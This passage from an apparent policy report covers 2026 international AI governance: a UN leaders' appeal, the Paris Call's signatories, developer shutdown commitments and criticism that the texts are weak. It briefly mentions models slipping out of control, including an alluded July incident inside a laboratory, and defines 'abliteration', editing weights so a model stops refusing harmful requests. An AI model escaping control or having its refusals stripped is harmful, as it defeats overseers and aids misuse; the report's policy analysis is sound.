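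The leaders also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. This came much closer to the agency that OpenAI proposed in May 2023 than any summit agreement had. But the leaders asked members only to "explore" the idea and did not say what the thresholds should be.

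Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries that back the appeal, in addition to the European Commission. The Finnish page lists 20, and the extra one may be Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list.

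### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), he wanted independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and developers to be accountable for what they build. Less than two years earlier, he had hosted the summit that moved away from these subjects. France had the same president throughout, so the events of 2026 are the most likely reason for the change.

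The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The participants committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned systems, "including loss of control". They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings.

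Developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and when only their own staff are using them. That promise could have mattered in July. The testing plan agreed at Bletchley Park covered tests before and after release, but not how a company should stop a model that caused trouble inside its own laboratory. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

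The companies also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The promised shutdown mechanisms do not help with models that others have already downloaded. The text proposes no solution to this problem, and it also praises the benefits of open models.

Accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI, but only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list is probably more reliable, because it comes from a government that signed.

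China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, perhaps because Trump's June order gave his department a leading role in the new testing programme. Only five of the sixteen companies that made commitments at Seoul are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI and Zhipu are among the eleven missing.

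CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call was too weak. The text supports that criticism. It has no deadlines, shared risk limits or penalties, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because it does not repeat companies' promise to abandon a model whose risks they cannot reduce. It mentions those commitments as part of the groundwork, but a company that signed only the Paris Call has not made that promise.

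Governments also have not produced the thresholds that ministers planned in 2024. If a new model helped 18 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous procedure, the nine countries would have no agreed way to decide whether that was too many.

### A revival or narrower security policy?

There is a good case that governments have returned only to security policy. The 2026 texts concentrate on hacking, weapons and failures of control. They don't mention extinction and no longer use the word "catastrophic", which Sunak worked hardest to get other governments to accept. The institutes' international network has dropped "safety" from its name. Trump's testing programme covers only cyber abilities, and his officials reject global governance of AI.

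But this description fits Washington much better than the countries that signed the two declarations. "Loss of control" was central to the British agenda in 2023, yet negotiators at Bletchley Park softened it to "issues of control". The Paris Call used the original phrase. The leaders behind the September appeal also went further on policy than the Bletchley Declaration. They wanted compulsory tests and raised the possibility of an international body that could verify what developers do. A government that feared only foreign hackers would have less reason to ask for these measures.

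The 2023 concern about catastrophic risk has returned in a more practical form, but with much less support. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a strong warning but accepted very few obligations. In Paris, nine countries endorsed more detailed measures, but the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers did not join them.

Britain has a chance to widen that support at the G20, which includes both the United States and China. It wants to take international AI standards there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). India, Brazil and some other G20 members have put development first, so Britain will probably have to offer them better access to AI if it wants them to agree to controls.
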